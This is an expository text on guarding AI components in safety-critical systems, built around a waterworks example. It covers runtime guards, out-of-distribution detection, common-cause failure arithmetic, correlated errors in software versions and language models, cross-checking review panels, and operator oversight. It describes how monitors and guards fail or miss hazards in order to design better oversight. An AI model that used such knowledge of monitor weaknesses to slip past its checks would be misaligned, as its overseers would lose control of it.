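A guard can also check whether conditions allow the AI to do its job. A report on safety arguments by Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) divides guards into three kinds, which check the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. The waterworks' trip at 4.77 m is a behaviour guard. An environment guard there would check that the day's conditions resemble the training records, and a health guard would check that the sensors work.

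Plausibility checks compare readings with physical limits or with each other. The reservoir level cannot rise more than 1 mm a second, so a reading that jumps 10 cm in one second is wrong. If the flow meter shows 0.5 m³/s arriving and the level reading doesn't change for ten minutes, either the town is drawing exactly that amount or the level sensor is stuck. These checks need no training data, and an engineer can explain every alarm.

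In *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving*, Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2023) built similar checks for a parcel delivery vehicle and tried them on a model car and a full-size one. Their guard measures the sharpness of each camera image and rejects any that are too blurred. It also uses lidar to check that the area the vehicle needs for braking is clear. If either check fails, the vehicle makes an emergency stop, and only a human driver can release it. A sharp image can still show something the AI has never encountered. The original concept included a second monitor to recognise situations unlike those already tested, but the project did not implement it.

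Detecting unfamiliar inputs is easy when a single number is out of range. If the training records stop at 4.50 m, the guard can switch to the fallback controller above that level. It is harder when each number is ordinary but the combination is new, such as heavy demand at three in the morning during a large fire. Developers then usually train another model to estimate how unusual an input is, but that model also makes errors. Bloomfield and Rushby favour a perception system that predicts its next sensor readings and treats a large error as a surprise. If a car ahead vanishes from view, one possible explanation is that a white truck, which the system failed to detect against the clouds, is now hiding it. The system might then slow down or change lanes. They expect this approach to provide only modest confidence. Slow drift is a separate problem, because each new input looks much like the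 last.

Even a good detector can raise too many alarms. The waterworks' controller issues 35,040 commands a year, and if the detector wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would raise about 350 false alarms for two unsafe commands. Owners also cannot assume that a published error rate will apply to their system, because it depends on which unfamiliar inputs the testers chose. A detector that can tell photographs of streets from photographs of animals may fail to flag a street in unusual light.

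Narrow operating limits reduce the number of unfamiliar inputs, but only if something enforces them. Uber's software would engage only on routes the company had mapped, while the operator was responsible for avoiding heavy rain and snow. The limits did not help in Tempe because the car was on a mapped route, on a dry road and within its maximum speed, and pedestrians do cross such roads away from crosswalks.

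Bloomfield and Rushby propose limiting the conditions each guard must handle, rather than the conditions the whole vehicle can drive in. One guard could combine forward radar with emergency braking for dense traffic. Another could use cameras and conventional software to look further ahead on highways and slow the vehicle when needed. A separate detector would select the guard that suits the conditions. Each guard then has a simpler task and raises fewer false alarms, but engineers must also assure the detector. Bloomfield and Rushby think the detector's task may be simple enough to do without AI.

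### Letting the guard use some of the AI's outputs

A more recent proposal, *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), relaxes the rule that a guard must never depend on the AI. It starts from an earlier guard that detects obstacles with lidar and a conventional geometric method. That guard provably detects any obstacle above a certain height, which increases with distance. The proof therefore also sets the maximum speed at which the car can still stop in time. But the guard has no lane information, so it makes an emergency stop for harmless objects beside the road.

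The new version takes the lane markings from the AI. Bansal and colleagues prove that this is acceptable if the AI's lane detection is independent of its obstacle detection, the function whose errors the guard protects against. If the AI misses an obstacle but detects the lanes correctly, the guard works as well as before. They do not let the guard use anything that the AI's obstacle detection depends on, because one error could then affect both.

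They tested the guards in a driving simulator, with ten runs for each combination of system and obstacle, and forced the AI to miss the obstacle every time.

| System | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle beside the lane |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | Collided in every run | Finished every run |
| Earlier guard | No collisions, finished none | No collisions, finished 1 in 10 |
| Guard using the AI's lanes | No collisions, finished none | No collisions, finished 7 in 10 |

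The guard can also send the missed obstacle's location to the AI's planner and request a new plan before it brakes. In a different simulator, this let the car finish 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane.

The improvement is large, but the proof has important limits. If lane and obstacle detection fail together, the new guard is more likely than the old one to allow a crash. The proof treats the two functions as independent because neither uses the other's output, but both rely on the same cameras and lidar, so low sun could disrupt both at once. The researchers also assume that every sensor works and that obstacles stand still. They say the guarantee still holds for obstacles moving away from the car, as on a highway, but it does not cover someone walking across the road, as in Tempe.

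### How guards go wrong

A guard that often intervenes needlessly puts its owners under pressure to delay it, raise its threshold or switch it off. Fear of false alarms led Uber to add its one-second delay, which used up most of the time left before the crash.

Rapid switching is a related fault. If the waterworks' guard returned control at 4.76 m while the AI was still commanding full flow, it could trip again ten seconds later. Repeated starts wear out the pumps, and each one disturbs the disinfectant dose, so the guard would create a new hazard. A wide gap between the two thresholds, like the pendulum's 1 and 0.1, prevents this. If the guard waits for the level to fall to 4.40 m, it would take at least six minutes of full pumping to trip it again. The owners could also require a person to approve the AI's return. With two unsafe commands a year, this would cost them little, perhaps a few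 nights of more expensive electricity.

A guard can work as designed and still miss a hazard it wasn't designed to detect. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave simulated cars faulty orders that were safe from moment to moment but ruined the trip, such as skipping a required checkpoint, entering a restricted area or wasting fuel. They tested each guard on 108 trips.

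| Guard | Trips completed | Ruinous orders detected | Average takeovers per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Simplex guard against unsafe driving | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Collision-avoidance program | 40% | 0% | 49.6 |
| Guard that also checks the mission | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

The zeros are unsurprising because those guards had no information about checkpoints or fuel. A waterworks whose only guard monitored the water level would also miss a wrong dose of disinfectant. The collision-avoidance program took over about 50 times a trip without improving the result.

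How far ahead the guard predicts also matters. When the mission guard predicted only one step ahead, it took over about 17 times per trip and the cars completed 52% of trips. When it predicted four steps ahead, it took over about five times per trip and the cars completed 72%. On trips without faults, the four-step version wrongly rejected 8% of acceptable orders. This rate varied between 1% and 11% for other settings, with no clear pattern, so these figures are rough. At the waterworks, 8% would mean about 2,800 needless rejections a year.

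In all 30 of the mission guard's remaining failures, the fallback controller had taken over but could not save the trip, and 24 involved unsafe driving as well as an unfinished mission. Tsai and Hariri's fallback controller slowed down and kept to its lane, which was often not enough in dense traffic. Designers tend to give most of their attention to the monitor, but switching in time does not help if the fallback controller cannot handle the situation.

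The waterworks has the same weakness. If the protective sensor wrongly reads 4.80 m during the morning peak, the guard stops the pumps while the town is drawing 0.6 m³/s. The real level then falls 1.2 mm a second, so a reservoir that stood at 4.00 m is empty in 56 minutes. The fallback controller will not restart the pumps, because it uses the same faulty sensor.

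## Adding redundancy that does not fail all at once

At the waterworks, a second protective sensor reading 4.00 m would conflict with the false reading of 4.80 m, but the guard could not determine which was wrong. With three sensors reading 4.00, 4.01 and 4.80 m, it could use the middle value and keep operating.

Taking the middle of three sensor readings works only while the sensors fail for different reasons. If frost makes two of them wrongly read 4.80 m, the middle value is wrong too.

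### Voting and standby

A channel is a complete path from a measurement to an action, such as a level sensor, a small controller and the switch it opens. How designers combine channels determines which kind of mistake becomes rarer. Suppose each channel misses high water on one demand in 100 and raises a false alarm in one week in 100, and that the channels fail independently.

| Who can stop the pumps | Missed per 10,000 demands | Needless stops per 10,000 weeks |
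|---|---|---|
| One channel alone | 100 | 100 |
| Either of two | 1 | 199 |
| Two, only if both agree | 199 | 1 |
| Any two of three | 3 | 3 |

*Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) describes the same options for self-driving cars, whose designers must decide whether one detector's report of an obstacle is enough. A needless stop is also dangerous at a reservoir that can run dry as well as overflow, so two-out-of-three voting suits it best.

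If two channels disagree and there is no third, the system can still go to a safe state. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes railway signals around Gothenburg, Sweden. Two separately written programs controlled the signals, which turned red whenever the programs disagreed. On the Airbus A310, a lasting disagreement between two programs disconnected the slats and flaps, and the pilots had procedures for landing without them.

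A standby channel waits until the working one fails and then takes over. Something has to detect the failure and make the switch, and someone has to test the standby now and then, because it could break without anyone noticing. A spare that the system never uses adds no protection, as with the second angle-of-attack sensor on the 737 MAX.

### When the backup meets the same input

Copying a part protects against wear, because two pumps rarely wear out at the same time. But every copy has the same design mistakes, so conditions that expose a mistake in one copy also expose it in the others. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* therefore warns against assuming that redundancy will work as well for software as it has for hardware.

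The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched on 4 June 1996, carried two units that tracked its position and orientation, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. The software came from Ariane 4, which gained horizontal speed much more slowly. Less than 40 seconds into the flight, a number related to horizontal speed grew too large for the 16 bits of memory reserved for it. The standby unit shut down, and the active unit followed a fraction of a second later for the same reason. The main computer then treated the active unit's diagnostic message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket broke up.

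The inquiry board found that the designers had planned for random hardware failures. Shutting down a faulty unit and switching to an identical spare is a sensible response to such failures. The calculation that failed was not useful after lift-off.

Something similar happened to British air traffic control on 28 August 2023. NATS, the company that runs it, received a flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris that included two navigation points with the same three-letter code, one in North Dakota and the other in northern France. The software that extracts the British part of each route confused the two and could not produce a valid result, so it stopped to avoid giving controllers bad data. The backup took over, received the same plan and stopped too, all within about 20 seconds. Staff had to enter flight plans by hand, and the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers.

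Both computers reached a safe state in the sense that stopping kept bad data away from the air traffic controllers. But a design that set aside the one plan the computers could not process, so that a person could examine it, would have kept the rest of the traffic moving. A second protective controller at the waterworks could fail in the same way. If both controllers run the same program, and it crashes whenever the flow meter reports a negative flow, both will crash at the same time.

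### The arithmetic of shared failures

Suppose the waterworks has two channels for stopping the pumps at high water, and each fails once in 100 demands. If they fail independently, they fail together once in 100 × 100 = 10,000 demands. With two demands a year, that means one overflow in 5,000 years.

Now suppose 5% of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both channels. Reliability engineers call this share β (beta). The shared failures occur on 0.05 × 0.01 of demands, or 5 in 10,000. The remaining 95% coincide only by chance, on (0.95 × 0.01)² of demands, or 0.9 in 10,000. The total is 5.9 in 10,000, or one overflow in about 850 years.

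| Share of failures with a common cause | Both fail, per 10,000 demands | One overflow in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 5,000 years |
| 1% | 2.0 | 2,500 years |
| 5% | 5.9 | 850 years |
| 10% | 10.8 | 460 years |
| All | 100 | 50 years |

If 5% of each channel's failures have common causes, those causes account for about 85% of the overflows. Adding a third identical channel would raise the average time between overflows from 850 years to only about 1,000, assuming the common causes disabled it too. If all three channels failed independently, the average would be 500,000 years. Halving the common-cause share to 2.5% would help more than adding a third channel, raising the average to about 1,450 years with just two channels.

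The 5% is an assumption, and owners will find it hard to measure the true figure. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence between programs that must be extremely reliable. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but add that engineers can gain modest confidence in independence and can detect signs that it is missing. An owner without such evidence should therefore not replace the 5% with zero.

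### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

One remedy for shared design mistakes is N-version programming, in which several teams write the program separately and the system takes a vote among their results. Knight and Leveson tested whether separate teams make mistakes independently.

Researchers asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine to write the same program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked alone from the same specification and were not allowed to discuss the project. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

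The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, about ten times as many as expected if they failed independently, and on some inputs eight failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped to invent the method, and several of his former students disputed the result. They blamed what Avizienis called a "casual programming process", weak testing, and a problem too small to allow much variety. Their own experiment with six programs had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

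Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, replied that counting identical faults does not show whether programs fail independently. In their experiment, many of the faults behind joint failures looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs, yet the same inputs exposed them. They found no failure rates in the papers on the UCLA experiment, and noted that its 64-page specification had dictated the algorithms, leaving the programmers little room to differ. A NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, in which one of the critics took part, also found that failures were not independent.

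The critics were right that students writing programs of about 550 lines are a poor guide to industry. Knight and Leveson accepted this limit, although one participant with more than ten years' professional experience wrote a program whose faults coincided with those of a student who had none. They objected to reliability figures that assume independence, which is a narrower conclusion than the one they are known for. Voting did help in their experiment. Groups of three voting programs failed on about 40 inputs per million, compared with 700 for a single program on average. If the programs had failed independently at that average rate, the groups would have failed on about 1.5 inputs per million.

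### Some inputs are hard for everyone

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains how programs can fail together even when their programmers never communicate. Of all the programs that competent people might write for a task, θ(x) is the fraction that get input x wrong, so it measures how difficult x is.

Pick two programs at random. On input x, each fails with probability θ(x), and neither choice affects the other, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

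P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

where p is the average failure probability of one program and Var(θ) is the variance of the difficulty. The independent estimate, p², is correct only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise it is too low.

Suppose half of all programs fail on each of the hardest 1% of inputs, and 0.5% of programs fail on each of the rest. One program then fails on 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.005 = 0.00995 of inputs, or about once in 100. Two programs fail together on 0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.005² = 0.00252 of inputs, or about once in 400. If their failures were independent, the figure would be 0.00995² = 0.000099, about 25 times lower. Majority voting among three programs cuts the failure rate only from about 1% to 0.5%, because the majority is still wrong on half of the hard inputs. On an input where 60% of programs fail, the majority of three is wrong 65% of the time, which is worse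 than a single program.

The formula assumes that both programs come from the same pool. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later extended it to programs developed by different methods, which may be prone to fail on different inputs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to write and test software, cites their theory as a reason to expect more from well-chosen differences in method. In the example above, suppose the second program's hard 1% of inputs does not overlap with the first's. The two then fail together on only 0.000075 of inputs, less often than if their failures were independent. Designers should therefore look for a second channel that is reliable on the inputs where the first is most likely to fail.

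### AI models that make the same mistakes

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents, which have made it easy to produce many versions of a program. The study combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million inputs, there were 429 joint failures, compared with 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Among pairs of programs in different languages that had both failed at least once, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs.

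The program has to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and one mistake in this check caused most of the trouble. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points are nearly in a line, a much smaller circle can contain them. Changing the programming language did not help, because the error was in the geometry.

Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but much of that gain came from outvoting one bad program. That program produced 10,469 failures, more than half the total, and without it the average for a single program would have been about 173. Voting works well against one unusually bad program that has passed acceptance testing, but it did much less about the mistake that many programs shared.

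Models answering questions show the same pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One likely reason is that better models no longer make the easy, scattered mistakes, so most of their remaining errors are on questions with a tempting wrong answer.

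In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined estimates of numerical quantities and separated each model's typical error on a question from the random scatter between its answers. The scatter was almost perfectly independent, but the typical errors of different models correlated at between 0.41 and 0.83 across four data sets. Eckhardt and Lee described this situation, in which the draws are independent but the questions are not equally hard. Averaging 30 answers from the same model removes the scatter but does not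 change the shared error.

A low correlation between pairs of models can be misleading. Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that no vote can succeed when every model is wrong, and that pairwise correlations cannot show how often this happens. Across 67 models from 21 providers, every model failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, compared with the 2.3% predicted from pairwise correlations. Seventeen problems is a small number, and an error in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail. Still, designers who want to know how often all their channels fail together should count those failures directly.

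Choosing models for their differences helps a little. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups picked for diversity with equally capable groups. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, but the difference was usually about one question in 100 or less. The largest reduction was 4.3 per 100, on the very hard Humanity's Last Exam, where the diverse groups also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered. That could be a good exchange for a protective system, since the system can hand the decision to something simpler when the models can't agree.

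All these measurements come from language models and the programs they write, so the percentages do not apply to a small learned pump controller, which is a different kind of model. The same cause would probably still produce shared errors in pump controllers, because two trained on the same waterworks' records would both lack examples above 4.50 m.

### Models that check one another

Cross-checking is easier than voting for the right answer, because one well-founded objection can be enough to block a dangerous action. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) tested this on made-up changes to cloud computing systems, such as opening a firewall or deleting old backups. Up to seven AI reviewers from different model families examined each change. They had different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator, and some roles could veto a change.

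| Checker | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| One model reviewing its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel of copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Panel with mixed models and roles | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The panel of copies did no better than one model reviewing itself, much as a second identical unit did not protect Ariane 5. Diversity can't explain all of the mixed panel's result, because the copies were of a compact model, while the mixed panel also included two leading general-purpose models. The reviewers' roles mattered too, since the panel approved 14.8% of unsafe changes when He and Yu gave every reviewer the same generic role.

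In a simulation where the reviewers' failures were fully correlated, unsafe approvals rose to 8.4%. A real panel's failures could unintentionally become more correlated, for instance if two suppliers began training on similar data. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends measuring the correlation again whenever a model changes, and notes that no panel, however large, can question the specification it works from.

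He and Yu wrote the scenarios and the correct answers themselves, and they exclude safety-critical physical systems from their claims. For the waterworks, a mixed panel might be useful for reviewing proposed changes to pumping schedules. It would be a poor substitute for a level switch, because every member would depend on the same reported water level.

### What makes two channels different

Separation between teams mattered less than people expected. All the joint failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment involved programs from both universities, which were about 3,000 miles apart. The teams shared a specification and a difficult piece of geometry, which was enough to make their programs fail together. It is more useful for a designer to ask which shared causes of failure each difference between channels removes, and which remain.

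| Difference between the channels | What it protects against | What can still disable both |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copies | Wear, a broken wire | Any design mistake, frost, wrong calibration |
| Separate teams | One programmer's slip | Hard parts of the task, errors in the specification |
| Separate training data | Gaps in one set of records | Situations that nobody has recorded |
| Different physics | A weakness of one kind of sensor | A shared power supply or reference mark |
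| A much simpler second channel | Faults hidden in complicated code | A hazard that nobody listed |

Backup sensors that rely on different physics are often the best value. At the waterworks, one sensor could measure the pressure at the bottom of the tank, another could bounce sound off the surface, and a float could open a switch. Silt can block the first, foam can confuse the second, and the float can jam, but few things would cause all three failures at once. The engineers would still need to look for connections between the sensors that don't appear on the wiring diagram. For example, if one technician calibrates every sensor against the same misplaced mark, all three will give the same wrong level.

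Cheng and colleagues suggest that a car could confirm the colour of a traffic light by radio as well as by camera, so that glare would not affect both. Bansal and colleagues paired a car's learned obstacle detector with a geometric one because copies of the learned detector would share its design faults.

Two perception systems with their own sensors differ more than two that share a camera, but Bloomfield and Rushby warn that they will form slightly different pictures of the road, and that it is hard to manage the differences without false alarms. Merging the pictures avoids this problem but can introduce new mistakes. A human operator is also a different kind of channel, but only if the operator has something to look at besides the faulty reading.

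Nuclear power stations avoid much of this by giving each channel a different job. As Bloomfield and Rushby describe it, a control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes to keep it within safe bounds, and a shutdown system stops it if that fails. The three differ in function and construction, but the safety argument relies on the shutdown system alone rather than multiplying their failure rates together. The limitation system makes expensive shutdowns rarer.

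### Pairing a complex channel with one that may have no faults

Multiplying the failure rates of two channels is unsafe because the same hard demand may make both channels fail. In 2012 Littlewood and Rushby showed that designers can instead multiply the probability that channel A fails on a demand by the probability that channel B contains any design fault that could ever make it fail in use. This makes sense only if channel B is so simple that it might have no such fault, in which case they call it "possibly perfect".

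Both channels can fail together only if A fails and B has a fault. A hard demand can make A fail, but it cannot put a fault into B, whose design was settled beforehand. So, once the two probabilities are known,

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B has a fault)

The result is an upper limit because it is based on the worst case, in which a faulty B fails every time A does. It holds even if the channels do not fail independently and no one understands how A works. A could therefore be an AI component, provided its owners have a sound estimate of how often it fails.

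Suppose the waterworks used a learned monitor that misses one demand in 100 as channel A, and a float switch wired directly to the pumps' power supply as channel B. If the engineers are 95% sure that the float switch's design has no fault, the chance that both channels fail on a given demand is at most 0.01 × 0.05, or 5 in 10,000. With two demands a year, that is at most one overflow in 1,000 years on average. This average combines a 95% chance that no design fault will ever cause an overflow with a 5% chance that the reservoir could overflow as often as once in 50 years.

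The bound covers only design faults, so the engineers must allow separately for a corroded switch or a jammed float. The bound holds only if channel B works entirely on its own, because even a perfect design can't help if it relies on A's broken sensor. The calculation also covers only missed demands, so needless stops require a separate calculation.

The most demanding condition concerns the engineers' own uncertainty. They don't know either probability exactly, and one misunderstanding could make both estimates too optimistic. If rainwater can enter the reservoir through a forgotten pipe, stopping the pumps will not prevent a flood, however well either channel works. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability C that both estimates are worthless, and assuming that the system then always fails. The limit becomes

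C + (1 − C) × P(A fails) × P(B has a fault)

where the last two probabilities now assume that no such misunderstanding exists. If C is one in 1,000, the limit rises from 5 to about 15 in 10,000, or one overflow in roughly 330 years. Two-thirds of that comes from the chance of a shared misunderstanding, so the engineers would gain more by checking the old drawings for pipes than by improving the learned monitor.

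## Keeping operators able to understand and take over

If frost makes two of the waterworks' three level sensors read 4.80 m during the morning peak, the guard stops the pumps, although the real level is 4.00 m and falling. An operator could save the town's supply by reading a gauge that the frost has not reached and restarting the pumps by hand. But the operator is a working check only if they find out in time, have a reading that doesn't come from the frozen sensors, remember how to run the pumps, and have the authority to overrule the guard.

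The phrase "human in the loop" doesn't establish whether these conditions hold. *Humanwashing* (2026) points out that describing a person as in, on or next to "the loop" does little to explain who controls or oversees what. The phrase could describe an operator who approves every command or one who gets a report the next morning.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating an industrial process can add to the operator's problems. Designers often automate because they think people are unreliable, but they leave people the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. In the Iberian blackout, one such task was switching in reactors by hand.

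Operators also lose skills they don't use. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced process operators moved a plant to a new setting smoothly, with very few actions, while inexperienced operators made it swing back and forth around the target. After years of watching a computer do this, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner. The operator also has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which demands more skill than normal operation.

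Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing before they can take over. In manually controlled plants, they might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over an automated plant starts without that knowledge.

Even highly motivated people can't stay alert for more than about half an hour while watching a display on which very little happens. Designers therefore add automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without thinking about them.

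Owners install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then ask the operator to check its decisions. At the waterworks, an operator can see that the learned controller has requested 0.4 m³/s, but can't tell whether 0.3 would have been better. The operator can only judge whether the result is acceptable, such as whether the reservoir will hold 1.44 m of usable water when the morning peak begins.

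A good controller can also hide a developing fault. If the waterworks' inlet pipe began to leak, the controller would run the pumps harder, and the water level would look normal until the pumps reached their limit. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to watch for such unusual changes and to fail obviously.

She suspected that the most successful automation needs the most training for its operators, because it gives them the least practice. If four operators shared the waterworks' shifts equally, each would face an unsafe command about once every two years.

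### Eighty-eight minutes without alarms

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people. It began in Ohio, where three of the power company FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees within 36 minutes of one another. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes how FirstEnergy's operators missed these events because their alarm software, which contained no AI, had stalled.

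| Time | On the grid and its computers | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm software stalls | Alarms stop, and no other alarm reports the loss |
| 14:27 | A line shared with the neighbouring company AEP trips and reconnects | No alarm; AEP phones at 14:32 |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails, 13 minutes after the main one | Charts keep scrolling but draw flat lines |
| 15:05 | The first line touches a tree and disconnects | No alarm |
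| 15:32 | The second line disconnects | No alarm; power plants start phoning about disturbances |
| 15:41 | The third line disconnects | At 15:42 an operator tells IT staff that "nothing seems to be updating" |
| 16:06 | A fourth major line disconnects | The failure spreads beyond Ohio |

By these times, 88 minutes passed between the last alarm and the first sign that anyone in the control room had recognised the computer failure. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by the industry's reliability organisation, puts the gap at more than 90 minutes.

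During that time, the operators took the lack of alarms as evidence that the grid was fine. When AEP phoned again at 15:19 about the earlier trip, a FirstEnergy operator replied that there had been no alarms, so there seemed to be no problem. The control system was still collecting valid measurements, and the operators could have checked them screen by screen if they had known they needed to. FirstEnergy's IT staff knew that the servers had failed, because the servers had paged them automatically. The staff restarted one at 15:08, but they didn't tell the operators or check with them that the alarms were working again.

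FirstEnergy had no map board, a wall display of the main lines and power plants that many other control rooms had. A board wired directly to the circuit breakers could have shown the first line out of service at 15:05, 37 minutes before the operator called IT, though one that took its data from the failed servers would probably have frozen like the charts. A few charts were wired directly and worked all afternoon, but they mainly showed the grid's frequency, which gave little useful information.

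Those 37 minutes mattered because the amount of demand operators needed to cut was growing. The Task Force calculated that cutting 500 to 1,000 MW around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have kept the fourth line in service. By about 15:46, operators would have had to cut at least 1,500 to 2,500 MW, and it may already have been too late, according to an earlier Task Force chapter, *How and Why the Blackout Began*.

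Even a better display might not have been enough. FirstEnergy's operators had never experienced a major disturbance or trained for emergencies on a simulator. The regional coordinator, MISO, received alarms about FirstEnergy's breakers, but its staff had to look up which line each breaker belonged to, and missed the alarms. One of MISO's main analysis tools was down for most of the afternoon, partly because an analyst had forgotten to turn its automatic schedule back on before going to lunch.

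### Why most alarms can be false

Too many alarms can leave operators as poorly informed as too few, because people stop responding to them. Suppose the waterworks' owners buy a monitor that looks for unsafe commands once a minute and wrongly raises an alarm on 0.1% of its checks. A year has 525,600 minutes, so the monitor raises

525,600 × 0.001 ≈ 526

false alarms a year, or about ten a week. Even if it also catches both of the year's unsafe commands, only 2 of its 528 alarms are real, or one in 264. An operator who assumed that every alarm was false would be right more than 99% of the time.

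The supplier's tests might not reveal the problem. In a test with 1,000 normal minutes and 1,000 dangerous ones, the same monitor would raise only about one false alarm for every 1,000 real ones, because danger is far more common in the test than at the waterworks. CISA and ASD's ACSC therefore want owners to know how a system's false positives compare with the base rate of true positives.

Several methods can reduce the false alarms, but each has a drawback. The figures below apply only if the monitor still catches both unsafe commands.

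| Change to the monitor | False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 526 | 1 in 264 | Operators stop responding |
| Stricter threshold, with a tenth of the false alarms | 53 | 1 in 27 | It may miss less obvious unsafe commands |
| One check an hour | 9 | 1 in 5 | At full inflow, the water can rise 3.6 m between checks |
| Alarm only after two bad checks in a row | 0.5 | 4 in 5 | A minute's delay, or 6 cm of water at full inflow |

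The estimate that waiting for a second bad check cuts false alarms to 0.5 a year assumes that the two checks go wrong independently. A false reading caused by a ripple on the water may be gone a minute later, but a badly calibrated sensor will still be wrong. If half of the false readings last into the next minute, about 263 false alarms a year remain.

Owners can also let software handle some alarms. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes that security teams have software handle more alerts by itself when staff are overloaded. The paper warns that this could train operators to approve the remaining alerts without properly checking them. To counter that, the software would save every hidden alert for a later audit and make people review a sample. The paper presents its main claim as a hypothesis that still needs testing: measurements of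 the surroundings can predict when people review alerts badly.

The waterworks' owners can use a simpler version of this idea. When there is an obvious safe action, such as limiting the inflow, the guard can take it automatically and record what it did. The operator then needs an immediate alarm only for problems that require judgement, such as conflicting sensor readings.

### What happens when professionals get AI advice

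AI advice is still new in control rooms. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, which offers operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines and is one of the first such tools in a grid control room. Much of the evidence about how people use AI advice comes from simulators and other professions.

Researchers worry most about over-reliance, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines as relying on AI without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. Ignoring good advice from AI is also a mistake, so an experiment has to measure both mistakes.

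*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 46 doctors working in dermatology. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, then read an AI's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the AI's answers, the doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, so the advice helped nearly five times as often as it harmed.

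The doctors' opinion of the citations made a large difference when the AI was wrong.

| What the doctor did | At least one citation seemed to support the AI | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Was wrong, and adopted the AI's right answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| Was right, and resisted the AI's wrong answer | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

The second row covers only 48 decisions. The researchers also didn't assign good and bad citations at random, so the questions with misleading citations may have been harder. Over-reliance may be worse in a control room than in the experiment, because the doctors had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's. An operator who gets the AI's advice together with the alarm has no earlier opinion to compare it with. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's policy statement *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*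 warns that people tend to start from an AI's recommendation and then look for information to confirm or reject it.

In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) had 47 people deal with faults in a simulated formaldehyde plant. About half of them had an AI that identified the likely cause and suggested what to do. The AI group reacted faster, had fewer alarms, followed the procedures more accurately and reported a lower workload. Both groups recovered the plant about equally well, but the AI group scored lower on overall performance.

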